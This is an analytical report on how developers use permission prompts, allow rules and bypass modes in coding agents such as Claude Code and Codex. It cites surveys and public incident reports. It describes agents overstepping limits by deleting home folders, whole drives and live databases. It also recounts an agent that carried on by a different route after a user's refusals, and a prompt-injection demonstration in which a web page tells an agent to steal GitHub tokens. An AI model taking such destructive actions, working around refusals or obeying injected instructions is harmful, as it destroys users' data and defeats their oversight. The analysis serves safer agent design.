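Claude Code's users refuse about 30 prompts in 1,000, far more than safety would require in that example. At least 29 of those 30 requests would be harmless. This can be expected because users also refuse requests to steer the agent. For example, a developer may refuse a safe command because the agent is testing the wrong module, and add a comment to tell it so.

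The approval rate does put a ceiling on the catch rate, but the ceiling matters only when dangerous requests are common:

| Dangerous requests in 1,000 | Catch rates consistent with 30 refusals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% to 100% |
| 10 | 0% to 100% |
| 30 | 0% to 100% |
| 100 | 0% to 30% |
| 300 | 0% to 10% |

So a 97% approval rate would prove carelessness only if clearly more than 3% of requests deserved a refusal. Neither company has published that share, but two figures suggest it's low. In the Codex snapshot, automated review denied 7 of the 720 requests, or about 1%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Both figures are weak evidence, because a reviewer model misses some dangers and users presumably wanted most of the irreversible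 actions. But if the true share is near 1%, the approval rate is compatible with any level of attention.

The Codex reviewer approved about 99% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users did, yet nobody would infer that the model was approving them by reflex. Its approval rate is more striking because Codex's sandbox had already handled the routine requests, leaving the reviewer with those most likely to need a refusal. Anthropic's suggestion that a 97% approval rate is a sign of reflexive clicking may well be right, but the rate itself adds little support. The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

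The drop in refusals from 7% of prompts in March to 3% in August is harder to explain. People may have been reading the prompts less. The models also improved in those months, and a better model proposes fewer commands that anyone would object to. Allow rules should have raised the refusal rate, because they remove prompts that users would have approved. Automated review arrived in March, and the people or tasks that moved to it may have had more refusals than those that didn't. Anthropic doesn't say which weeks either figure covers or whether it counted the same kinds of prompt both times, so the drop could also be partly due to how the figures were measured.

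Both companies also count prompts rather than people, so a developer who answers 200 prompts a day affects the approval rate as much as twenty developers who answer ten each. If the heaviest users also approve the largest share of their prompts, the typical user approves less than 97%.

### Why plans get more refusals

Claude Code can present a plan in ordinary language before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, so at least some of them readily say no to the agent. This is evidence against the idea that developers approve whatever appears in a dialog.

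It's less clear that users pay more attention to plans than to commands, because a plan has more in it to object to. Suppose a plan contains 16 decisions, and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the same as for a permission prompt. The chance of accepting all 16 is 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The user would then reject 39% of plans, which matches the published figure, while taking no more care over each decision than over a command. The decisions in a real plan aren't independent, and the number 16 was chosen to fit, but a plan for restructuring a login module could easily contain that many.

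Developers also have opinions about plans, such as whether to rewrite a function or patch it, but few have a view on whether the agent should run `npm test`. Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive, since no work has started and the developer may only be asking for a revision, whereas refusing a command stops a job halfway.

Even if people do read plans more carefully than command prompts, this doesn't help much in choosing between habituation and reasoned neglect, because both theories predict it. Plans are rarer and look different from command prompts, so people should habituate to them more slowly. They are also more worth reading, because catching a wrong approach early can save an afternoon.

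A practical conclusion would be to ask users to approve the plan instead of each command. That can catch mistakes visible in the plan, but not actions the agent adds later or a malicious build script that neither the user nor the agent anticipated.

Developers also often object after the work is done. *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset by Baumann and colleagues, contains about 18,000 coding-agent sessions from 707 public software projects, with data up to early September 2026. In the Claude Code sessions analyzed, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of their messages. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in the project's saved versions. These units differ from Anthropic's, and open-source developers who share their sessions may be unusually picky. Still, a developer who approves commands without reading them may be checking the code, which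 is the part they care about. Reviewing afterwards is a reasonable way to catch bad code, but it can't undo the leak of a private key.

*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) examined 7,581 sets of changes that Copilot had submitted to public projects. No human intervened in 58% of them. When someone did, the median was two rounds of exchange with the agent. The 58% figure isn't an approval rate, and "no intervention" could mean that the changes were fine or that nobody looked closely.

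### The spread of allow rules

Half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as `python` or `node`, which it considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command.

It's unclear whether these two percentages are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who had written a rule. Anthropic's wording fits the first reading better. On that reading, 49.5% of active users had written a rule and 48% had a broad one, so hardly anyone who wrote rules wrote only narrow ones. Even on the second reading, about 24% of active users had a broad rule, and so had given the agent something close to bypass mode for shell commands. A count of sessions in bypass mode would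 miss them.

At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit in "a sizable minority" of internal users, who let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. They also found a settings file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which lets Codex start a second copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* mentions rules for `zsh`, a shell that can run any command, and for `find`, which sounds harmless but can run another command, such as a delete, on every file it finds. Neither company gives numbers.

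Anthropic's engineers say that many users set up these blanket rules for convenience. They probably also do it because narrow rules don't stop the prompts. Agents constantly write short throwaway scripts, and a narrow rule made for one doesn't match the next, so users can only stop the prompts about Python by allowing all of it. Some users will have understood what they were giving up, but others will have thought they were only letting the agent use a programming language.

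This is better evidence for the second link, from frequent prompts to removing them, than the approval rate is for the first. A rule only prevents future prompts, so someone who writes one evidently wants fewer of them. But having seen too many prompts may not be the reason. They may have expected the prompts to be pointless, or copied a colleague's settings file on the first day.

The share of users who have a rule can keep rising even if they write rules at a steady pace, because rules stay in a settings file until someone removes them. New users lower the share. At five points every five weeks, the share would pass 100% within a year, so the growth has to slow.

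### How many people use bypass mode

The 62% figure counts both people who once clicked "don't ask again" for the test command and people who run everything in bypass mode. Someone in the first group may still read every other prompt with care, so the figure doesn't measure how many people have given up on prompts. The published figures don't include a breakdown of the 62% between the two groups.

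The share of sessions is more informative, at 25% for Claude Code and 13.4% for Kiro, but it doesn't show how many people use bypass mode. If ten users out of 100 always use it and run 30 sessions a month each, while the other 90 never use it and run ten each, bypass mode accounts for 300 of 1,200 sessions, or 25%, with only 10% of users. Most users turning it on now and then could just as well produce the same share.

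Both companies count only interactive sessions, which leaves out scripts and scheduled jobs, where nobody is present to answer prompts and bypass mode is presumably more common. They also don't separate sessions on a developer's own laptop from those in a disposable container. Anthropic gives no period for its figure and Kiro's covers a single week, so the gap between 25% and 13.4% doesn't show that Claude Code's prompts were more annoying.

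Giri and Raina write that after enough interruptions, many Kiro users switched on `trust-all-tools`. Trębacz and colleagues likewise say that frustrated Codex users move to Full Access. These are informed observers, and they may be summarizing unpublished records. Their published figures can't confirm the explanation, because Kiro counted the setting at the start of the session, before any prompts had appeared. A user who began with all tools trusted may have been reacting to prompts in earlier sessions, following a habit, or preparing for a job that had to run unattended. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes being unable to start a large task "and walk away" as a limitation of the old default.

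Much more useful data would show how many people turned on bypass mode partway through a session and how many prompts they had answered just before. Both companies could probably produce this from records they already keep.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

The February 2026 autonomy study comes closest to showing how people's settings change as they use an agent. Anthropic looked at interactive Claude Code use by people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Among those with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, meaning the agent worked without any manual approval. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Automated review didn't exist in Claude Code yet, so it can't explain these figures.

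Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced people. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 9% is a share of turns, whereas the 40% is a share of sessions, which can each contain many turns.

The experienced users in the study are some of the most intensive users Claude Code has. It appeared 152 days after the earliest of them signed up, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more, including weekends and holidays.

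Part of the rise is probably because lighter users never reach high session counts. Suppose that one new user in six is a heavy user who runs 45% of sessions on auto-approval, and the other five run 15% that way. The average for new users is then 20%. If only the heavy users reach 750 sessions, the average more than doubles to 45% by that point, although nobody changed their behavior. Following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would show how much of the rise comes from people changing their behavior, but Anthropic doesn't report having done so.

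Cursor reports that 86.6% of its most engaged group had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of Codex users have three or more agents running at once at some point each week. People who work this way have a reason to turn off prompts even if they have answered only a few, because each prompt delays an agent until they respond.

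Anthropic says the gradual rise suggests that people steadily come to trust the agent. But an average can rise smoothly even if each person switches abruptly, as long as they switch at different times, and irritation can also build up gradually. Data from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence for trust. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People who see an agent succeed more often have good reason to check it less. The agent's improvement also makes the curve for outside users harder to interpret, because anyone's 750th session came later than their tenth, and often with a better model.

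Annoyance with the prompts would produce the same curve. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. But people in their first 50 sessions already ran a fifth of those sessions on full auto-approval. Fifty sessions can include hundreds of prompts, so some of those people may have been fed up by then, and others may have brought the habit from another agent. Still, that rate is about half of what the heaviest users reach, and it was present nearly from the start, before long experience with Claude Code could have worn anyone down.

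The default setting matters for all of these explanations. New users started with a setting that asked before most actions, so they could only move toward fewer prompts. In the usage data, someone who had always wanted fewer prompts but took a month to find the setting would look the same as someone who had learned to trust the agent or grown tired of the prompts.

Long absences seem unlikely to explain most of the use of auto-approval in January 2026. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, so most turns were too short for the user to go anywhere, and only about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. However, a single long turn in a session is enough to make a user want the prompts off, and Johnston and colleagues found that people were giving Codex much larger tasks by June.

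### Whether monitoring replaces approval

The rise in interruptions is Anthropic's main evidence that experienced users still supervise the agent. Anthropic interprets it as a switch from approving each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when it goes wrong.

The increase in auto-approval can explain the rise in interruptions only if people watch auto-approved sessions very closely. Suppose that the interruption rate depends only on whether a session has prompts, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. For a move from 20% to 40% auto-approval to raise interruptions from 5% of turns to 9%, people would have to interrupt about 1% of turns in sessions with prompts and 21% in sessions without them. Some difference makes sense, since a person who is asked can refuse and has less need to interrupt, but a twentyfold difference seems too large. Something else must be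 contributing, and Anthropic suggests that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

The study also doesn't show that the people who interrupt the agent are the ones who auto-approve. Both rates rise with experience, but the interruption rate covers all sessions, including those with prompts. One group of experienced users could be watching closely with prompts on, while another auto-approves without watching.

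Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Smaller shares came from people who had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the reasons listed, although the list covers only about two-thirds of interruptions. People who interrupt are mostly supervising the quality of the work. They may catch an agent drifting toward something harmful if the drift is slow and visible.

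Monitoring is also limited by timing. A prompt holds the command until someone answers, but a person who is watching can react only after the command has started, and deleting a folder takes less time than reading the line that reports it. Three months after the autonomy study, Anthropic said this kind of oversight was also fallible, because the user has to be technical and attentive enough to notice a problem. It expected monitoring to work even less well for people who run several agents at once, as nearly all of Cursor's most engaged users do, according to Cursor's figures.

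## What developers say about approving and skipping

Usage records show how often developers skip approvals, but not why. Two surveys from the second half of 2026 asked developers how they handle permission prompts, and several developers have published their reasons for keeping or skipping them. These accounts are better evidence of what developers intend to do than of how carefully they read the prompts.

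### How carefully developers say they read

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and based a survey on the interviews. Of the 115 people who completed it, 107 answered the questions about permissions, which allowed several answers.

| Answer | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
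| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Refuses blanket permission and prefers to be asked each time | 22.4% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Checks requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Checks unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Is more careful at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |

The other eight people said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission. Some of them may have been running in bypass mode, in which case the table leaves out the people who skip the most prompts.

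The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so at least 24 people said this without also saying they read carefully. Some may look only at the part they consider important, since 31.8% said they check which file the request names and 25.2% said they look at the command or title. Others may think they are more attentive than they are.

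Most respondents say they save their attention for requests that are risky or unexpected, which fits reasoned neglect. Majorities also say they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator rights (56.1%). But this strategy works only if people notice the risky requests among the routine ones. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, though they had little at stake.

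Interviewees said they paid less attention when prompts became familiar or too numerous, when a sandbox contained the agent, or when they were short on time. One worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring", the interviewee said. That could be habituation or a reasonable conclusion from experience. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, read nothing, tested the result and shipped it. Fewer prompts would save someone in that position a few clicks, but probably wouldn't make them read the remaining ones.

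Attention can also rise. One interviewee became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to check the actions it asks to take much more closely than other developers do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed developers who use coding agents. They kept 203 of 583 responses after removing duplicates, suspected bots and people who answered implausibly fast. They asked how often respondents approved seven types of action without close review. These included reading secrets, running destructive commands and connecting to outside services.

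Of the developers surveyed, 64% said they often or very often approved at least one of the seven types of action without a close look. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Wu and colleagues treat the answers as reports of a habit, not as mistakes, because approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be sensible.

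Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. But developers who inspected diffs, which show the changes to a file line by line, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands, without close review.

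Developers might be watching the agent instead of reading its requests, and 57% said they watch its output and step in when needed. But more had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). Developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, and there was no sign that they compensated with other safeguards.

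Some of the answers suggest that developers don't match their attention to the stakes. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported more approval without close review for six of the seven action types. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave an agent, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for 2%. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more in practice than the stakes of each task.

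### Why awareness of incidents went with less scrutiny

Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these 147 developers, 103 (70%) often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 20 of the 46 (43%) who knew of none.

Wu and colleagues express the difference as an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. They are 103/44, or about 2.3, for the first group and 20/26, or about 0.8, for the second, so the odds ratio is about 3. The first group is only 1.6 times as likely to approve without close review (70% compared with 43%), not three times.

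Heavy users of agents might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Wu and colleagues therefore adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had come to the survey. The odds ratio fell only from 3.02 to 2.76 (95% interval 1.32 to 5.78), so those differences explain little of the gap.

Heavier use could still explain the link between knowing of an incident and approving without close review, because two people who have both used agents daily for a year may answer very different numbers of prompts. In an invented group of 200 daily users, suppose half answer a hundred prompts a day and half answer five. Among the heavy users, 95% know of an incident and 80% often approve without close review. Among the light users, the figures are 50% and 30%. Within each half, knowing of an incident makes no difference to how people approve. Yet in the whole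 group, 63% of those who know of an incident often approve without close review, compared with 35% of those who don't, an odds ratio of about 3.2. The two halves have to differ a lot to produce this result, but daily users may well differ that much.

Careless approval could also have led to some of the incidents people knew about, so the survey doesn't show that learning about incidents makes developers careless. But it doesn't support the idea that warnings will make them careful, either.

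Neither survey included a question about how many prompts people saw. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that developers look less closely as requests accumulate within a session, the first step in the over-asking explanation, but they leave testing this to future work. Both surveys also relied on people who chose to take part, many recruited through social media or professional contacts, and neither recorded how anyone actually answered a prompt.

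### Reasons for skipping approvals

Developers give at least seven reasons for approving or skipping prompts in interviews and posts, but these sources don't show how common each reason is. The right-hand column is an inference about what would happen if an agent asked only a few times a day.

| Stated reason | If prompts were rare |
|---|---|
| There are too many prompts to read | Would mostly disappear |
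| Answering them slows the work down | Would shrink along with the number of prompts |
| The prompts are impossible to judge | Would shrink, because people would have more time for each, but unclear prompts would stay unclear |
| Several agents are running at once | Would shrink, though each prompt would still hold up an agent |
| The agent has to work unattended | Would remain until prompts almost never appeared |
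| A sandbox or backups limit the damage | Would remain |
| The model seems trustworthy | Would remain |

The first two reasons most directly support the over-asking explanation. One of Salerno's interviewees saw "no way" to go through all the requests. Another, who sometimes goes straight to bypass mode, said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster. Zhong and colleagues likewise say that people who turned off prompts accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session.

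*AllowedTools vs YOLO mode* describes a developer who started running agents in bypass mode because approving every file read felt like babysitting, but later went back to some checks after finding that allow rules offered a better balance. Since the developer gave up bypass mode once there was another way to get fewer prompts, the number of prompts was probably the reason for using it. This is one person's account, but it fits the over-asking explanation more closely than anything in the two surveys.

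In *Designing agentic loops* (2025), Willison calls approvals tedious, but his stronger objection is that they make agents much worse at solving problems by trial and error. An agent that can try twenty fixes in a row may find one that works, but this method is less appealing if a person has to approve each attempt. Reducing the number of prompts would remove this objection only if routine attempts could run without approval.

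Willison describes bypass mode as a different product when the work is unattended. In one example from *Living dangerously with Claude* (2025), Claude Code got a new text-recognition model running on unfamiliar hardware. This took 40 minutes and three further instructions, while Willison had breakfast and worked on other projects. It was one of three such projects in 48 hours, none of them a priority. Experiments like these might not be worth doing under manual approval, because they would take attention away from more important work.

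Developers can leave an agent unattended without using bypass mode. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight under automated review, according to Anthropic.

Other developers skip approvals because they think little can go wrong. In *Dangerously Skip Permissions*, a developer describes repeatedly asking, "Why am I the limiting factor here?" and usually concluding that they didn't trust the models. The developer then gave Claude a separate user account without administrator rights, where it can change files only in its own folders and shared ones. Three of Salerno's interviewees also pay less attention to requests when the agent works in a controlled environment. Wu and colleagues asked what would make people give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, 34% limits and supervision, and 19% ways to contain or undo mistakes,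 all of which people could want without being tired of prompts.

The complaint that prompts are impossible to judge is partly about how many there are. A commenter on *--dangerously-skip-permissions*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports approving requests without looking closely because Claude Code makes about 100 an hour and it takes time to work out whether any of them is dangerous. Hossain and colleagues measured 33 seconds per decision with the screen that worked best. At that rate, answering 100 prompts would take 55 minutes of each hour.

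### The case for bypass mode

Some developers defend bypass mode as the safer choice. In *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, Fisher, an engineer at the software company Granola, is more nervous about engineers who don't use it than about those who do. Fisher says approval becomes a reflex. The agent asks to write a script, which is harmless, and then to run it. The script has a bug, so the agent edits it and asks to run it again. After a handful of requests, reading them feels like work and the last ten were fine, so the developer approves the next one without much thought. By then the developer is effectively in bypass mode, but still has to sit at the keyboard to approve each request.

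Fisher would treat an agent like a new employee. A company gives an employee an account instead of reading every script they run, and each service a script contacts decides what that account may do. If the agent has its own limited credentials, the same policies will apply to it for as long as it runs, whereas a person approving its actions will eventually make a mistake.

This is a good argument for limiting credentials, and the low catch rate among Anthropic's testers supports its premise. It is a weaker argument for bypass mode, because a developer can limit an agent's credentials and keep the prompts on. Fisher says the mode forces developers to set up proper limits, but it works just as well on a laptop full of production passwords, and Willison thinks most people who run agents without approvals simply take the risk. Limiting credentials for outside services also doesn't protect unsaved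 work in the project folder, because the agent has to be able to change files there.

*What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (Zechner, 2025) describes pi, an agent with no permission prompts. Zechner calls other agents' security measures mostly "security theater" because an agent that can write and run code has many ways around them. Cutting off the agent's network access would be the only sure way to stop it from leaking data, but would also make it mostly useless.

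That reasoning is more persuasive about determined attackers, who can disguise a harmful command or hide it in a script, than about accidents. An agent about to delete the wrong folder by mistake usually isn't disguising the command, so a developer who reads the prompt can refuse. Zechner adds that everybody runs in bypass mode anyway to get work done, but three-quarters of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in some other mode. Zechner says anyone uncomfortable with pi's full access can run it in a container.

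### The case for keeping checks

In one talk to Claude Code users, Willison argued both that you should always skip permissions and that you never should. The audience cheered only the first claim.

Willison worries about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In one demonstration, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a web page containing a request for debugging help, with instructions to find GitHub access tokens on the user's machine and send them to an outside address. This kind of theft is possible whenever an agent can see private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can send information out. Willison recommends running the agent in a sandbox with strict limits on network access, preferably on someone else's computer.

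The LessWrong post responds to developers who say that agents aren't dangerous yet. Models improve every few months while people keep their old habits, so a risk that was acceptable when someone first turned prompts off may grow without that person reconsidering it. The author wants people to decide explicitly which losses they can accept. Others say the benefits outweigh the risks. The author agrees that agents are very useful, but considers a simple comparison unreliable because the benefits are much easier to see than the risks. The author recommends putting hard limits on the damage first, then being as productive as possible within them.

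Willison and the LessWrong post recommend much the same thing as Fisher, which is to restrict what the agent can reach. Neither proposes reading prompts more carefully. They disagree mainly about how safe it is to run an agent before those restrictions are in place.

People who defend approving individual actions tend to be those who still do it. One of Salerno's interviewees reads the requests, though he or she finds it exhausting, and once saw an agent ask to delete the C drive, the main disk on a Windows computer, when it was supposed to be working in a confined environment. Someone approving requests by reflex might have allowed it. The interviewee also ran into a limit of manual approval when an agent, after several refusals, stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected those refusals.

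Other developers keep manual approval on to steer the agent. They may barely read the commands, but they can see from the requests when the agent is starting on something they didn't ask for, and stop it before it wastes time and money. This fits Wu's finding that misunderstandings prompt more interventions than risky commands do. An agent that asked only about dangerous actions would be worse for these developers, because they use the harmless requests to follow what it is doing.

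## Reports of damage when approvals were off or unread

Arguments about bypass mode depend partly on the damage agents have done in it. Zhong and colleagues compiled the largest collection of cases, analyzing 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users report faults to a tool's maker, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61 and Cursor for 37. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

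The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An AI agent then labeled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work and refined the definitions. They classed 158 reports as incidents (confirmed harm), 49 as exploits (a demonstrated attack), and 83 as weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated harm).

Besides lost files, the collection includes more than a dozen complaints that an agent kept prompting after the user had saved an allow rule or turned prompts off. In one, Claude Code ignored saved rules because of a bug in how it handled file paths, which pushed users toward `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Fixing these faults would have spared users the extra prompts without removing any protection they wanted.

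Of the 207 incidents and exploits, 44% involved unwanted writes, 39% involved deletions and 17% leaked secrets. The unwanted writes included replacing source code with placeholder text. Among the cases where the outcome was known, 40% caused some permanent loss. Another 31% were easy to reverse, so a working prompt would have saved those users little.

### Several causes at once

| Source of the problem | Reports | Main types, which can overlap |
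|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Failed guardrails (147), rigid policies (130) |
| User review | 105 | Automatic approval (80), uninformative prompts (31) |

The three totals add up to 491, or about 1.7 per report. Only 72 reports don't involve the harness, so at least 33 of the 105 that involve user review also involve the harness.

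Cursor's agent got the quotation marks in a delete command wrong and wiped more than 350 GB from a drive, in a case that Zhong and colleagues classify under both the model and the harness. The user had turned on two settings meant to protect files. According to a support reply in the Cursor forum thread *Critical incident*, one of these settings, External-File Protection, limits only the agent's editing and writing tools and doesn't apply to delete commands in the terminal.

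Because of this overlap, the larger counts for the model and the harness don't mean approvals matter less. Approvals exist to catch the model's mistakes, and a user is more likely to need them when the other guardrails fail.

The count of 80 shows that automatic approval played a part, but not why people had chosen it, though some individual reports give a reason. One Cursor user turned off delete protection because the agent needed to clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Fewer prompts about other actions wouldn't have removed that need. Steve Yegge, a programmer quoted in Willison (2025), keeps giving agents more permissions to see how far they can raise productivity. One agent with access to production systems wiped a database password and locked Yegge's network. Yegge calls running agents without permission checks "dangerous and stupid", but evidently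 finds the results tempting.

In the 31 reports of uninformative prompts, people did get a chance to refuse. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, a common command for installing Python software. As with `npm test`, the prompt doesn't show the code that will run. They also reproduce a prompt that Codex displayed when asked to replace one word in one file. It showed a dense line of shell code that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. One option was to stop being asked about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any file the user can change.

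The collection has no separate category for clear prompts that people approved without reading, but it does contain such a case. Claude repeatedly used `rm -rf` to delete a user's configuration files, and the user approved the command each time without reading it. The published counts don't show how common this is, so they provide little evidence on whether frequent prompts reduce attention.

Outsiders can also exploit permissive settings to steal credentials or run their own code, as security researchers have demonstrated.

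### Sandboxes that users gave up on

In 41 reports, a sandbox blocked legitimate work or failed to protect the files inside it. Zhong and colleagues observe that repeated requests to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox push users to disable it.

Users who turn off the sandbox to escape frequent prompts lose a check that is arguably more valuable than the prompts. A sandbox that blocks writes outside the project does so whether or not the user is paying attention, while a tired user who turns off only the prompts may lose little protection. In Codex, the obvious way to avoid the prompts is Full access, which also removes the sandbox.

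However, some users stopped using the sandbox because they couldn't do their work in it. Codex's sandbox blocked common test runners on Macs and access to the graphics processors that people need for machine learning. Fewer prompts would not have helped these users, who needed a sandbox that allowed those tasks.

In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users describe losing files while using Codex. One user had turned on Full Access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts. While the agent was trying to copy a code repository, the user noticed that a folder wouldn't open and the desktop icons had disappeared. After a restart, about 240 GB of files were gone. Another user had asked Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project folder, but it started deleting from the whole C: drive, and the user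 lost 700 GB. That user accepted part of the blame and warned others about full access. On March 7, 2026, a third user reported losing files from the desktop and several project folders, also with Full Access on.

A working sandbox should have prevented most of this damage, because many of the files were outside the project. A prompt is less certain to have prevented it. The second user had requested deletions and would have expected to see delete commands. If the prompt had named the C: drive, a careful reader could have refused. But in another Windows case in Zhong's collection, Codex passed a delete command through several shells that parsed it incorrectly, and the command emptied the whole workspace instead of the intended folder. That command might have looked correct in a prompt.

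### When a prompt might have helped

In July 2026, people began reporting that GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's newest model, had deleted their files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the investor Matt Shumer lost almost everything on a Mac and acknowledged using full-access mode. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" and that the deletions most commonly happened in full-access mode without a sandbox or automated review. The model tried to point `$HOME`, a variable that normally holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

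A prompt to delete `$HOME` should alarm anyone who reads it, but a user who had seen the model redefine the variable might have taken the deletion for routine cleanup, which is how the model apparently treated it. Many others might have approved without looking, as most of Anthropic's testers apparently did. A sandbox that blocked access to the personal folder would have been more dependable than a prompt. Automated review might also have caught the command. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* says such review is meant to block actions like this.

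OpenAI later changed Codex to check what a deletion command would delete before running it. It also blocked one way full access could come on unintentionally, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Decoder. Some users may therefore have run Codex without checks they never chose to turn off.

The same model caused the developer Bruno Lemos to lose data from a live database. A screenshot in eWeek's account shows a message from the model saying that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Requests to run tests are among the most ordinary prompts from a coding agent, so even an attentive developer could easily have approved this one.

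In another case, the user probably couldn't have judged a prompt even if one had appeared. Google's Antigravity, a coding tool with a built-in agent, erased an entire D: drive while in Turbo mode, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*. The agent was supposed to clear a project's cache of temporary files, but the delete command mishandled quotation marks and applied to the whole drive. Despite the headline, the user was not a developer and knew only a little web programming, according to a Register interview reprinted by the AI Incident Database. A prompt would have shown a plausible command for the requested task, with an error that many professionals would miss.

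In October 2025, Mike Wolak lost everything in a home directory even though permission prompts were on. Claude Code ran a delete command that started at the root of Wolak's Linux system and deleted every file it had permission to remove. The security company Adversa AI says that Wolak approved the command and that the permission system hadn't detected how much it would delete. Zhong's summary of the same report adds that the logs didn't capture the exact command, so it's impossible to tell whether a careful reader would have spotted the danger.

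Permission prompts do prevent some harm. When a user asked Copilot to move a file, it proposed deleting an entire folder, and the prompt stopped it. The mistake was easy to see because the command plainly didn't match the request. Prompts are most likely to work in cases like this, provided someone reads them.

### What the reports leave out

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from GitHub issues about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. No report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 episodes the person noticed only after damage had occurred. These figures are weaker evidence against prompts than they seem, because Yan included a report only if an agent had apparently crossed a boundary the user relied on, or a control had failed when the user tried to intervene or recover. Someone who read a prompt, refused it and carried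 on working would rarely file a public report, because nothing went wrong, and so would not usually appear in the sample.

The episodes are better evidence about what happens once an action starts. People fully contained the problem in only 6 of the 30. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, then ran a Git command to undo its changes without checking for the user's unsaved work. Users who monitor an agent closely instead of using approvals rely on this kind of intervention.

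Public reports also can't show how often harm occurs per session, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. The 80 cases with automatic approval make up 28% of Zhong's collection, close to the 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions that start in bypass mode. The similar percentages don't show that bypass mode is as safe as manual approval, because the collection covers 13 harnesses and includes flaws that harmed nobody.

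Sottiaux's observation that most of the deletions happened in full-access mode has the same limitation. Suppose 70 of 100 deletions occur in that mode. Full-access sessions would be seven times as likely as others to end in a deletion if they made up 25% of all sessions, but equally likely if they made up 70%. They may also be longer or involve riskier tasks.

It is equally hard to tell whether users who read the prompts fare better. Reports seldom include how the person answered earlier prompts in the session, and someone who clicked "yes" without reading may prefer to leave that out. A fair comparison would need users who read the prompts and users who don't, doing similar work with the same agent.

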